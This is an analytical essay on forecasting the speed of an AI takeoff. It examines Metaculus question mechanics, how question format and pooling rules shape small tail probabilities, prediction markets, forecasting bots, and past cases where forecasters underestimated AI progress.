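| Length of takeoff | Lognormal | Logistic on a log axis | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under one day | 0.03% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Under one month | 4.4% | 5.9% | – |
| Under six months | 21% | 21% | – |
| Over 600 months | 6.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |

The two curves pass through the same quartiles and give similar probabilities for six months, but their probabilities for one day differ about twelvefold. The one-day figure therefore depends much more on the shape of the curve. Adding the compulsory 0.1% brings the logistic estimate to about 0.5%, which leaves roughly 0.7 percentage points unexplained.

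An older, higher minimum might explain most of the rest. In its May 2023 specification for software developers, Metaculus (2023) required two values named "low" and "high" to be at least 0.0099 for questions with bounds. The specification doesn't define them, but they look like the shares of probability beyond each end. If so, nobody could then put less than about 1% below one day. Forecasts on this question also last a long time. By default a forecast expires after a tenth of the question's life, and question 9062 is open from December 2021 to January 2150, so a forecast from 2022 could remain active for nearly thirteen years. The crowd figure gives recent forecasts more weight but still includes old ones.

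This would also help explain why the one-day figure fell from 2.1% to 1.2% while the median takeoff time got shorter, since newer forecasts made under a lower minimum would pull the figure down. But a 1% minimum can't account for all of the 2.1%, or for the 3.9% and 3.1% that forecasters gave on the related question about a superintelligent oracle. The oracle figure moved by 0.8 points while the number of forecasters rose by only two, so a few new or revised forecasts can evidently shift it.

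Some forecasters may have assigned probability to a takeoff of under a day without intending to. Suppose a person thinks a takeoff will probably last around six months, with quartiles of one month and three years, and enters a single logistic curve. That curve implies a 4% chance of a takeoff of under a day. When Metaculus first introduced open ends, the site calculated the probability beyond the edge of the range from the curve, and forecasters could not set it by hand. They can now adjust it with extra curves and weights, but a person who cares about the middle of the distribution has little reason to do so.

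Other forecasters might expect the first system that meets the criteria for weak AGI to be superintelligent already, which makes the gap zero. If Metaculus simply averaged the curves, four or five of the 320 forecasters giving 50% to this outcome would be enough to raise the crowd's probability from 0.5% to 1.2%, whereas they would have little effect on a median. Some people may also have made a mistake, such as reading the months as years.

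Metaculus' API provides a question's individual forecasts, which would distinguish the explanations fairly well. If the minimum is responsible, many forecasters should have exactly the same share below one day, and that share should change on the date when the rule changed. If the shape of the curves is responsible, the share should be larger for people with early medians and should match the logistic formula. If a convinced minority is responsible, a handful of forecasts should have tens of per cent below one day, often entered as a separate curve at the edge. Mistakes are harder to spot, though one could look for people who gave a contradictory answer to the oracle question. The API also provides the crowd forecast with and without the extra weight on recent forecasts, and comparing the two would show how much of the 1.2% comes from older forecasts.

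At the slow end, the crowd gave 4 or 5 percentage points more than either curve, which none of the minimums can explain. The excess is probably there because the probability above 600 months includes "never". A person who expects weak AGI but no superintelligence can express that belief only by putting probability above 600 months. When Metaculus announced open ends, it gave the example of a date question where the probability above the upper bound could be treated as "never".

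### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest known format effect comes from a public survey on human extinction that accompanied the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Respondents who answered in percentages gave a median extinction risk of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of some unlikely events for comparison, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports a much smaller gap between the groups in the tournament itself, where the median expert put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

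The survey changed both the unit and the comparison events, so it can't show which one mattered. One reader of the announcement thought that a list of very unlikely events would pull answers down more than the unit would. Another expected the unit to matter even with few examples, since people usually see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections, and noted that a 0.1% chance of extinction feels low while a 1 in 1,000 chance feels high, though they are the same. An experiment with four groups would separate the two effects by giving each unit to one group with comparison events and to another without them.

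Neither answer is a good estimate of what the public believes, because both mostly reflect the format of the question. The people who said 5% may have meant "very unlikely" and chosen a small whole number. The people who said 1 in 15 million may have placed extinction somewhere on the list of rare events they had just read.

For yes/no questions, Metaculus accepts no probability below 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. The lognormal estimate for a takeoff of under a day is about 1 in 3,000, so a forecaster who agreed with it couldn't enter it. This limit probably has a much weaker effect on forecasts of a takeoff of under six months, which forecasters consider quite possible.

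### Sliders, years and round numbers

The other format effects are smaller, but they shift the middle of a distribution as well as its tails. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, researchers asked people to predict the findings of three studies that a development economics journal had provisionally accepted. They randomly varied the reference values people saw, the units, whether people typed a number or moved a slider, and the slider's range. These changes generally had little effect on forecasts, but people given wider slider ranges made higher forecasts throughout the distribution.

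The two Metaculus takeoff questions fit the pattern from the slider experiment. Question 9062, whose scale runs to 600 months, has a longer median than the oracle question, whose scale runs to 360. However, an oracle ought to arrive sooner anyway, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the scale.

Crosetto and de Haan paid 372 people recruited online to copy 24 distributions, some of them lopsided or with two peaks, using one of four entry tools. People who drew a curve by clicking and dragging points were faster and more accurate than people who used an imitation of Metaculus' sliders, and earned $2.92 on average against $2.23. The sliders did better only when the shape was erratic and people had fifteen seconds. A single set of sliders can't draw the two-peaked distribution of someone who expects either a very fast takeoff or a very slow one. Metaculus lets forecasters add more curves,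 but the imitation did not.

When participants themselves forecast the temperature in New York on 4 July 2022 and 4 July 2042, the tool they used made little difference. This is reassuring for ordinary questions, but it may not hold for unfamiliar ones, because people have a fair idea of how hot New York gets in July. Neither experiment compared a linear axis with a logarithmic one, and that choice could matter most for forecasts of takeoff length.

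The AI Impacts surveys also tested the effect of fixing either the year or the probability in the question. Some researchers gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Others gave the chance that it would exist after set numbers of years. Both formats give points on the same curve, but the fixed-year answers implied later dates.

AI Impacts asked about takeoff only in terms of its chance within two years and within thirty. The researchers' median answer for two years was 10%. If the same pattern holds for takeoff, researchers asked how many months it would take to reach a 10% chance would give an answer shorter than two years. The difference in format could then account for some of the gap between the researchers' 10% and the 25% to 50% that Metaculus users gave for the same two years.

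People also overuse round numbers, most often 50%. In Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, 5,366 Dutch adults judged the chances of events such as catching flu or dying within ten years. People who typed a number used 0%, 50% and 100% more often than people who clicked on a line running from 0% to 100%, and the difference was largest among those who were weak with numbers. Answers on the line predicted people's health and behaviour at least as well, so their greater variety wasn't just noise. In earlier work, people who answered 50% were more likely than others to say that nobody could know the chances.

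A few people who write 50% to mean "don't know" can make up most of the average for an unlikely event. If nine people in ten give a one-day takeoff a 2% chance and the tenth writes 50%, the mean is 6.8%, while the median is 2%.

Magnifying the part of a response line between 0% and 1% helps with small probabilities, but critics pointed out that showing the magnified section to everybody invites low answers. In 2011, Bruine de Bruin and two colleagues avoided this problem by asking first on an ordinary line, then showing the magnified section only to people who had answered 1% or less. Fewer people then answered 0%, and the answers better predicted people's attitudes and reported behaviour. The same procedure would suit a question about a one-day takeoff.

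Fine distinctions between ordinary probabilities carry real information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 geopolitical questions into broad bins like those that US intelligence agencies use for terms such as "unlikely". Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate across a broad range of forecasters. With seven equal bins, the lowest runs from 0% to about 14%, so a 1.2% chance of a one-day takeoff and a 10% chance would become the same forecast. But the result also held when extreme forecasts were excluded, so it is mostly evidence about distinctions such as 30% against 40%, not about whether forecasters can tell 0.03% from 1.2%.

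### Whether experts are less affected

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, replying in a personal capacity to readers of its announcement, doubted that the format had affected the tournament's participants as much as the public. The employee said most of the experts had already formed views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The employee also said the size of the effect had surprised the team, which had not spent much time on this issue when designing the tournament.

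The Dutch survey gives this reply some support, since the format mattered less to people who were good with numbers. But it still mattered to them, and even leading experts in decision analysis give different answers when the categories change. A reader pointed out that a group could be "less affected" than the public and still be affected a lot, because the public's answers moved by a factor of a million. If a switch to "1 in X" cut the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000, both groups would be far less affected than the public. But the superforecasters' 1% would become 1 in 100,000 and the experts' 6% would become about 1 in 170,000, which would make the experts the more optimistic group.

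The public survey did not include either group, so the size of the effect on them is unknown. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledged the broader problem in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), where he said "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He thought that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low, but that it was still important to record and compare them.

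Avital Morris, writing with the institute, described plans to test whether well-paid top forecasters contradict themselves when judging tiny probabilities, and to test them in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities. The institute was also trying a format in which people say whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as a lightning strike. A commenter on the plans thought the direction of the errors mattered as much as their size. The commenter argued that people who believe a risk is 0.000001% will often say 0.001%, because the larger figure already sounds like the most unlikely thing imaginable, and that few will make the opposite mistake. If that is right, small published probabilities are more often too high than too low.

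Most published takeoff forecasts come from Metaculus users and AI researchers, who differ from both groups in the tournament. Metaculus users regularly enter percentages and see their scores, so they probably resemble superforecasters more than the public on this point. The researchers who answer AI Impacts' surveys know the subject but may rarely put numbers on unlikely events. Neither Metaculus users nor these researchers have much practice with probabilities below 1%, where the response format matters most.

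## How individual forecasts become a crowd's tail

The common rules for combining individual forecasts into one figure usually agree when most people answer around 50%. In the tail, they can differ by a factor of ten or more when applied to the same forecasts.

### Ten forecasters, five crowd forecasts

Suppose ten people forecast the probability that a takeoff will last under six months. Two say 30% and eight say 1%. The mean is 6.8% and the median is 1%.

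A third rule is to average the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of the probabilities p. The log-odds are −0.85 for 30% and −4.60 for 1%. The mean across the ten people is −3.85, which converts back to a probability of 2.1%.

Trimming means dropping the most extreme answers before averaging. Extremising means pushing the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, for example by multiplying its log-odds by 1.5.

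| Rule | Crowd forecast | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.8% | The chance for someone who thinks one of the ten is right but has no idea which |
| Trimmed mean (highest and lowest answers dropped) | 4.6% | The same, without the most extreme person on each side |
| Mean of log-odds | 2.1% | A compromise on a scale where going from 1% to 2% is as big a step as going from 30% to 46% |
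| Median | 1% | What the person in the middle believes |
| Mean of log-odds, extremised by 1.5 | 0.3% | What the ten might think if each had separate evidence and they shared it all |

The two forecasts of 30% contribute 6 of the mean's 6.8 percentage points. The median does not depend on how high those two forecasts are. If both rose to 99%, the mean would rise to about 21%, but the median would stay at 1%.

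Averaging log-odds is sensitive to very low answers. If one of the eight answers changed from 1% to one in a million, the mean would fall by 0.1 percentage points, but the log-odds result would fall from 2.1% to 0.8%. A single answer of 0% would make the crowd's forecast zero, though forecasting sites prevent this by setting a minimum probability.

An advantage of averaging log-odds is that the result is the same whether people update on news before or after pooling. Suppose some news multiplies everyone's odds of a fast takeoff by ten. The log-odds forecast goes from 2.1% to about 18% either way. With the mean, updating the 6.8% gives 42%, but averaging the ten updated forecasts gives 24%. The second figure is lower because averaging still gives everyone equal weight, although the news is a reason to give more weight to the two people who had expected it.

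Extremising makes sense when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. If ten people each know a different reason to doubt a fast takeoff, someone who knew all ten reasons would doubt it more than any of the ten people. But people who forecast takeoffs have mostly read the same public arguments, so the case for extremising their forecasts is weak.

Metaculus used to publish a second crowd forecast, the "Metaculus Prediction", which it deprecated in November 2024. Metaculus says this forecast weighted people by past performance and then extremised the result. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, against 0.108 for the ordinary crowd forecast. A later analysis, *exploring metaculus community predictions*, reports 0.122 against 0.127 across all questions. Errors in probabilities near 1% barely change a Brier score, so these small gains don't show whether weighting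 and extremising helped in the tail.

### Which rule each source uses

For yes/no questions, Metaculus takes the median of the forecasters' probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, it takes the median for each option and rescales the medians so that they add up to 100%. For numerical questions, including takeoff length, it averages the forecasters' probability curves. In all three cases, the public forecast gives recent answers more weight. The Metaculus probabilities of a takeoff under six months or under a day are therefore weighted means, so a small minority of forecasters can raise them a lot.

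AI Impacts reports medians for its questions on what follows HLMI. If most people give a low probability and a few give a high one, the median is lower than the mean, as it is for the ten forecasters. Reporting medians could therefore explain part of the gap between the AI researchers' 10% chance of superintelligence within two years and the 25% to 50% from Metaculus.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports medians for most questions but means for the three scenarios for 2030, because medians of several options need not add up to 100%. The experts' mean for the "rapid" scenario was 23% and their median was 20%.

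### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

There are two ways to average curves. One is to choose a length, such as six months, and average the probabilities that forecasters give to anything shorter. The other is to choose a probability, such as 5%, and average the lengths that forecasters give as their 5th percentile. If Fᵢ(t) is forecaster i's probability of a takeoff shorter than t, Qᵢ(u) is their quantile for probability u, and there are N forecasters, the two averages are

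F(t) = (1/N) Σ Fᵢ(t) and Q(u) = (1/N) Σ Qᵢ(u).

For example, two forecasters might have lognormal distributions with a σ of 1, one with a median of four months and the other with a median of ten years.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Average of probabilities | Average of quantiles, in log months | Average of quantiles, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under six months | 66% | 0.1% | 33% | 10% | 1% |
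| Under one month | 8% | Below 0.001% | 4% | 0.1% | 0.002% |

If one forecaster expects a takeoff to last about 4 months and another expects about 120, averaging their probabilities produces a curve with two humps, one around each forecast. Averaging their quantiles produces a single hump in between, around lengths that neither forecaster thinks likely. The position of that hump also depends on the scale, because the midpoint between 4 and 120 months is 62 months on an ordinary scale and 22 months on a logarithmic one. Averaging probabilities gives the same result on both scales.

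Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved that averaging forecasters' probabilities and averaging their quantiles give distributions with the same mean, and that the quantile average always has the lower variance. On economists' forecasts of growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the quantile average did better both when the probability average was overconfident and when it was underconfident.

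That is good evidence for quantiles on familiar economic quantities, but other researchers advise against using quantiles. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) recommends testing both methods on each application, which nobody can do for AI takeoffs yet.

Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, offer advice for predictions that nobody can check. They work on infectious diseases, where planners often need projections for scenarios that may never occur. They suggest choosing a rule according to why the predictions differ. If each prediction is a noisy version of the same distribution, the differences are errors, and averaging quantiles cancels them. If the predictions describe different possible futures, averaging probabilities keeps those differences, because

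variance of the pooled curve = mean of the individual variances + variance of the individual means.

Some disagreement about takeoffs is probably noise from careless use of the sliders or different readings of "superintelligent". But forecasters also disagree about real questions, such as whether a shortage of computing hardware would stop the feedback loop, so averaging probabilities seems the better choice.

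Averaging forecasters' probability curves can make the combined curve too wide. Howerton and colleagues note that an average of perfectly calibrated curves is itself calibrated only if the curves are identical. The extra width may offset some of the individual forecasters' overprecision, but not necessarily by the right amount.

Trimming can narrow or widen the pooled curve. Dropping the highest and lowest probabilities at each takeoff length narrows it, and taking the median is the extreme version of this. Dropping the middle probabilities widens it, which suits forecasters who are overconfident but agree with each other. For a very fast takeoff, dropping the extremes removes the forecasts of the people who think one is most likely.

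### Disagreement and doubt

When a crowd forecast is the mean of individual forecasts, a 20% chance of a fast takeoff can come from 100 people who each think the chance is 20%, or from 20 people who are certain it will happen and 80 who are certain it won't.

Murphy and colleagues split the variation in LEAP's forecasts into uncertainty within each person's forecasts and disagreement between people. Across the questions that let experts express uncertainty, individual uncertainty made up 49% of the total variation in experts' forecasts and disagreement made up 51%. Among members of the public, individual uncertainty made up only 37%.

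For one question, experts forecast the share of American ride-hailing trips that would be in self-driving cars in 2030. The typical expert gave quartiles of 8% and 35%, while the quartiles of the pooled curve were 6.9% and 46%.

Disagreement among forecasters has a larger proportional effect on the crowd's forecast further into the tail. Suppose that individual curves and the spread of opinion are both bell-shaped, and that each accounts for half of the variance in the crowd's forecast. Where the crowd gives a 5% chance to anything more extreme, the median forecaster gives about 1%. Where the crowd gives 2.3%, the median forecaster gives 0.23%, and where the crowd gives 0.13%, the median forecaster gives about 0.001%.

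If LEAP's even split also held for the July 2025 Metaculus forecast of takeoff length, the forecaster in the middle of the crowd would give about a 13% chance to a takeoff under six months, compared with the crowd's 21%, and about 0.8% to one under a month, compared with 4.4%. The split may well differ on Metaculus, because its users volunteer and can read each other's comments.

LEAP's pooled curves are poor evidence about tails. Murphy and colleagues usually asked for only the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, fitted a standard curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. They warn that the results may be less reliable in the tails, because everything beyond the quartiles is extrapolated. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub also set the extreme tails by assumption in one of its pooling methods. According to *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, it collected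 23 percentiles from each team and treated anything below the 1st or above the 99th as impossible.

### Who is in the crowd

Metaculus orders each person's latest forecast from oldest to newest and weights the nth in proportion to e^√n. With 320 forecasters, the newest forecast gets 2.9% of the weight, about nine times an equal share. The oldest 160 together get 0.4%. The crowd's forecast is about as stable as an equally weighted average of 65 people's forecasts.

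This makes it easier to explain why the crowd gave 1.2% to a takeoff of under a day. After allowing for the shape of the curve and the site's current minimum, about 0.7 percentage points were left over, and one person who had recently given 25% to that outcome could account for all of them.

It also weakens the explanation that old forecasts, made when the minimum was about 1%, raised the figure. The number of forecasters grew from 283 in November 2024 to 320 in July 2025, so at least 37 forecasts were made in those eight months, and these had about two thirds of the weight. Even if every older forecast was at the old minimum, together they would have added only about 0.3 percentage points.

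The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age, so on a question that few people visit, the newest forecast keeps the largest weight even if it is a year old.

A small crowd's mean forecast of an extreme outcome can depend heavily on who happens to be in the crowd. Suppose that a fifth of all possible forecasters would give the outcome a 30% chance and the rest would give it 1%. A random group of ten includes none of the 30% forecasters about one time in nine, which makes the mean 1%. It includes four or more of them about one time in eight, which makes the mean at least 12.6%. The median would be 1% in nearly all groups.

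Forecasters also choose whether to take part. LEAP's researchers reweighted their experts to match the population they had sampled from, and the typical forecast didn't change. Economists, computer scientists, people in industry and policy specialists gave similar answers. Of 408 comparisons between these groups, 32 showed a significant difference, about as many as chance would produce. But weighting by profession can't correct for people volunteering because they find fast takeoffs plausible. That effect could be strong for Metaculus question 9062, where every forecaster is a volunteer.

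### Forecasts by AI systems

Metaculus leaves bots out of its crowd forecasts by default, so its takeoff figures come from people, some of whom use AI for research. AI systems have recently become good enough to be an alternative crowd. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (BenWilson, 2026) analysed a Metaculus tournament held in early 2026. On 99 shared questions, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots by an average of 1.25 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a similar result on its own benchmark in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

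All 99 questions resolved within a few months. Telling a true rate of 2% from one of 4% would take about 480 questions. The bots did beat the professionals on numerical questions, which ask for a whole distribution, but there were only 21 of these.

Other evidence about the bots' tail forecasts is indirect. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bot makers set a minimum and a maximum for their bots' forecasts. A bot with a minimum of 1% gives the same forecast whether the estimated chance of a fast takeoff is one in a hundred or one in a million. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, lists overconfidence and mistakes in applying probability among the bots' remaining flaws.

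The professionals make tail errors too. They did better on 64% of the shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Under a logarithmic score, a large loss usually comes from giving a low probability to what happened. Metaculus published an example, a question about how its own bots would place in a forecasting cup. The professionals gave 0.7% to the outcome that occurred, and the bots gave it 81%. The bots were lucky, since they had not found the cup bots' rankings at the time, which were 277th and 299th.

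Takeoff questions are also conditional on the arrival of weak AGI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute is now studying this problem with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can replay a game many times from the same saved position and count how often each outcome occurs. With enough replays, they could also check whether a forecast of 1% is right.

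AI forecasts may add little independent information. Good Judgment, a company known for its human superforecasters, argues in *Not So Fast* that AI systems may be repeating market prices, citing a correlation of 0.994 between those prices and GPT-4.5's forecasts. The company competes with AI forecasters, but others have raised the same concern. *the copier line* reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. An AI system asked about takeoff length might repeat the Metaculus forecast, including its 1.2% probability of a takeoff lasting less than a day.

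Adding more AI systems doesn't necessarily help. In the 2026 tournament, teams of two to ten bots scored about −2 against the professionals, while the best single bot scored −4.5. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. Many bots also run on the same few models and probably share their errors. If so, their forecasts would agree more than they should, and pooling them would produce a tail that is too thin.

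### Markets as a pooling rule

On Metaculus, someone who has studied a question for years can't give their forecast more weight than a newcomer's guess. A commenter quoted in *Metaculus and medians* objects to this and would prefer to bet large amounts when confident. Prediction markets allow that, so they weight beliefs by the money bet on them.

If each of the ten forecasters has $100 and bets to maximise the long-run growth of their money, a ticket that pays $1 after a fast takeoff will cost 6.8 cents, the same as the mean forecast. The price rises to about 22 cents if the two who believe 30% have $1,000 each and the others still have $100, and falls to 1.7 cents if the two have $100 each and the other eight have $1,000.

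The price also depends on how much of their money people bet. If all ten traders start with $100 and bet all of it, the price settles at 20 cents, because the two believers' $200 then buys 1,000 tickets and the other eight's $800 buys the 1,000 opposing tickets at 80 cents each. The market then shows 20%, although eight of the ten traders think the chance is 1%.

Bold betting may be one cause of the favourite–longshot bias, the tendency of bettors to overpay for unlikely outcomes. At racetracks, people lose more per dollar on outsiders than on favourites. The bias may also arise because people enjoy a small chance of a large win. Either way, a market price near 1% is more likely to be too high than too low.

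Correcting such a price is expensive when the contract has years to run. To bet against a ticket priced at 1 cent, a trader ties up 99 cents to earn one. Suppose a trader's belief is b, the interest rate elsewhere is r, and the contract pays out in T years. Trading is worthwhile only if the price is outside the range from

b / (1 + r)ᵀ to 1 − (1 − b) / (1 + r)ᵀ.

A trader who thinks the chance is 1%, and who could earn 3% interest elsewhere, would not trade a contract that resolves in four years at any price between 0.9 and 12 cents. So they would not bet against a price of 10 cents. If the wait is ten years, the upper limit rises to 26 cents. Fees widen the range, and interest paid on stakes narrows it.

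A market on a very fast takeoff has another problem. Alexander points out that markets can cover only observable events that allow a payout. A takeoff that ended normal economic life might be easy to observe, but the winners could be dead, the exchange could have closed, or money might buy very little. Let v be the value of a dollar after a fast takeoff, relative to its value otherwise. A trader who believes the chance is b should pay at most

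bv / (bv + 1 − b).

Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of a fast takeoff, and that a dollar would then be worth a tenth as much to them, should pay at most 2.4 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it happens. A trader with the same 20% belief who expects to lose their job and need the money badly might value a dollar three times as much after a takeoff, and should then pay up to 43 cents. Nobody can convert the price into a probability without knowing what the traders expect money to be worth after a takeoff. Play money has the same problem, since a high rank on Manifold would be worth little if the site had closed.

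## What happened when AI outcomes fell in the tail

Forecasters have given small probabilities to several AI events that then happened. These cases are the closest thing to a track record for forecasts of a very fast takeoff. In most of them, forecasters underestimated AI. It is less clear whether they also underestimate how fast a takeoff will be.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast near-term AI progress as well as human extinction. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI specialists an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, which is gold-medal standard.

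Participants also forecast the best AI scores on three standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). In its own review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) compared these forecasts with the actual results. Superforecasters had given the actual MATH result a probability of 9.3%, and specialists had given it 21.4%. The corresponding probabilities were 7.2% and 25% for MMLU, and 20.1% and 43.5% for QuALITY. Across all four questions, the average probability given to the actual results was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for specialists.

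The forecasters with the best general record did worst on AI, and copying the specialists would have improved every one of these forecasts. The specialists' forecasts were also too low, but by less.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

Forecasters missed by more on the Millennium Prize Problems. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, and their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. Benjamin Todd, who sits on FRI's LEAP panel, had himself given a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027. In summer 2026, Alexander reports, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with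 AI followed in November. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, was one of the few people to predict anything like this, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Solutions to these problems tend to cluster, because a system able to solve one is much more likely to be able to solve another. If they arrived independently at the rate that a 5% chance implies, two or more would arrive in the same half-year, as happened here, only about 0.13% of the time.

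The LEAP forecasts are harder to grade. The panel estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. For 2030 the median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* interviews Dan Mayland, one of the superforecasters, who gave 2%, 40% and 80% for the three dates. He gave 2% for 2027 because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute says so. The institute waits at least two years after publication, and until mathematicians generally accept the proof. A solution announced in September 2026 therefore can't count by the end of 2027.

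Mayland's 2% will probably earn an excellent Brier score, even though AI solved a Millennium problem more than a year before the deadline, because the Clay Institute is unlikely to recognise the solution in time. Recognition took seven years after Grigori Perelman published a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved before 2026. The wait for recognition also makes the 20% for 2030 ambiguous. A panelist who gave AI a 50% chance of finding a solution in time, and the Clay Institute a 40% chance of recognising it by 2030, would have answered 20%. The 5% for 2026 and the researchers' forecast of 2054 are clearer evidence that forecasters underestimated AI.

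### Scores, hours and revenue

Most AI forecasts are for quantities, so their error can be measured as the distance between the outcome and the median forecast. Todd's review compares the LEAP panel's forecasts from 2025 with what has happened since. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* does the same for forecasts from a separate survey about the state of AI at the end of 2025.

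| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems), end of 2025 | 40% (survey median) | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), end of 2025 | 88% (survey median) | 81% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 60% (survey median) | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges), end of 2025 | 62% (survey median) | 82% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was above most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
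| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest task that AI completes 80% of the time, in hours of skilled human work, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

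In the two FrontierMath rows, one group forecast the 2025 score almost exactly, while Todd, who was more bullish than most of LEAP, underestimated progress. By the end of 2025, AI had already passed the score Todd expected a year later. AI reached 94% more than three years before 2030, the year for which Todd had forecast 97%.

### The nearest test of takeoff itself

None of these questions concerns the feedback loop that would drive a fast takeoff, but one forecast by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, does. The group runs a model of how AI speeds up AI research, using each member's own assumptions. In August 2026 it reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. Even in the most aggressive version, which used Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions, the probability that AI would speed up progress by at least 1.7 times by November 2026 was under 4%. In November,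 Lifland and colleagues concluded that the speed-up had reached about 1.7 times.

They drew that figure from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

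Scores on Anthropic's own version of a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. That is 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72, which would put the speed-up from AI at about 1.7 times the old pace.

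This observation is weak evidence of a forecasting failure. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. With the 80% share unchanged, the speed-up from AI would be 1.1 at the bottom of that range, 1.3 for the all-developer figure and 2.5 at the top. The central estimate is right at the threshold that was unlikely under the model, so the true value could easily be below it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

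The case against the model is much weaker if the measurement is noisy. Suppose METR would report about a doubling 80% of the time if the true speed-up from AI were at least 1.7, and 20% of the time if it were lower. Suppose also that the model puts the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 at 4%, and a rival forecast puts it at 30%. A perfect measurement showing a speed-up that large would favour the rival by 7.5 to one. METR's report of a doubling would favour it by (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.2) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.2), or about 1.7 to one.

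The forecasters themselves changed their minds by much more than that. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance that before 2029 a company would have AI researchers good enough to replace its whole human research staff. In November every member of the team thought this would probably happen in 2027. They say METR's report was the biggest reason, though several cruder extrapolations also pointed to late 2027 or 2028.

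*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own team had also not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone, because some of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. Forecasters outside the company therefore couldn't fully observe the speed-up they were forecasting.

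Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if METR is right, the speed-up of the researchers themselves must be far larger than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

1. Capability comes from better algorithms multiplied by more training compute. If compute grows as before, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast.
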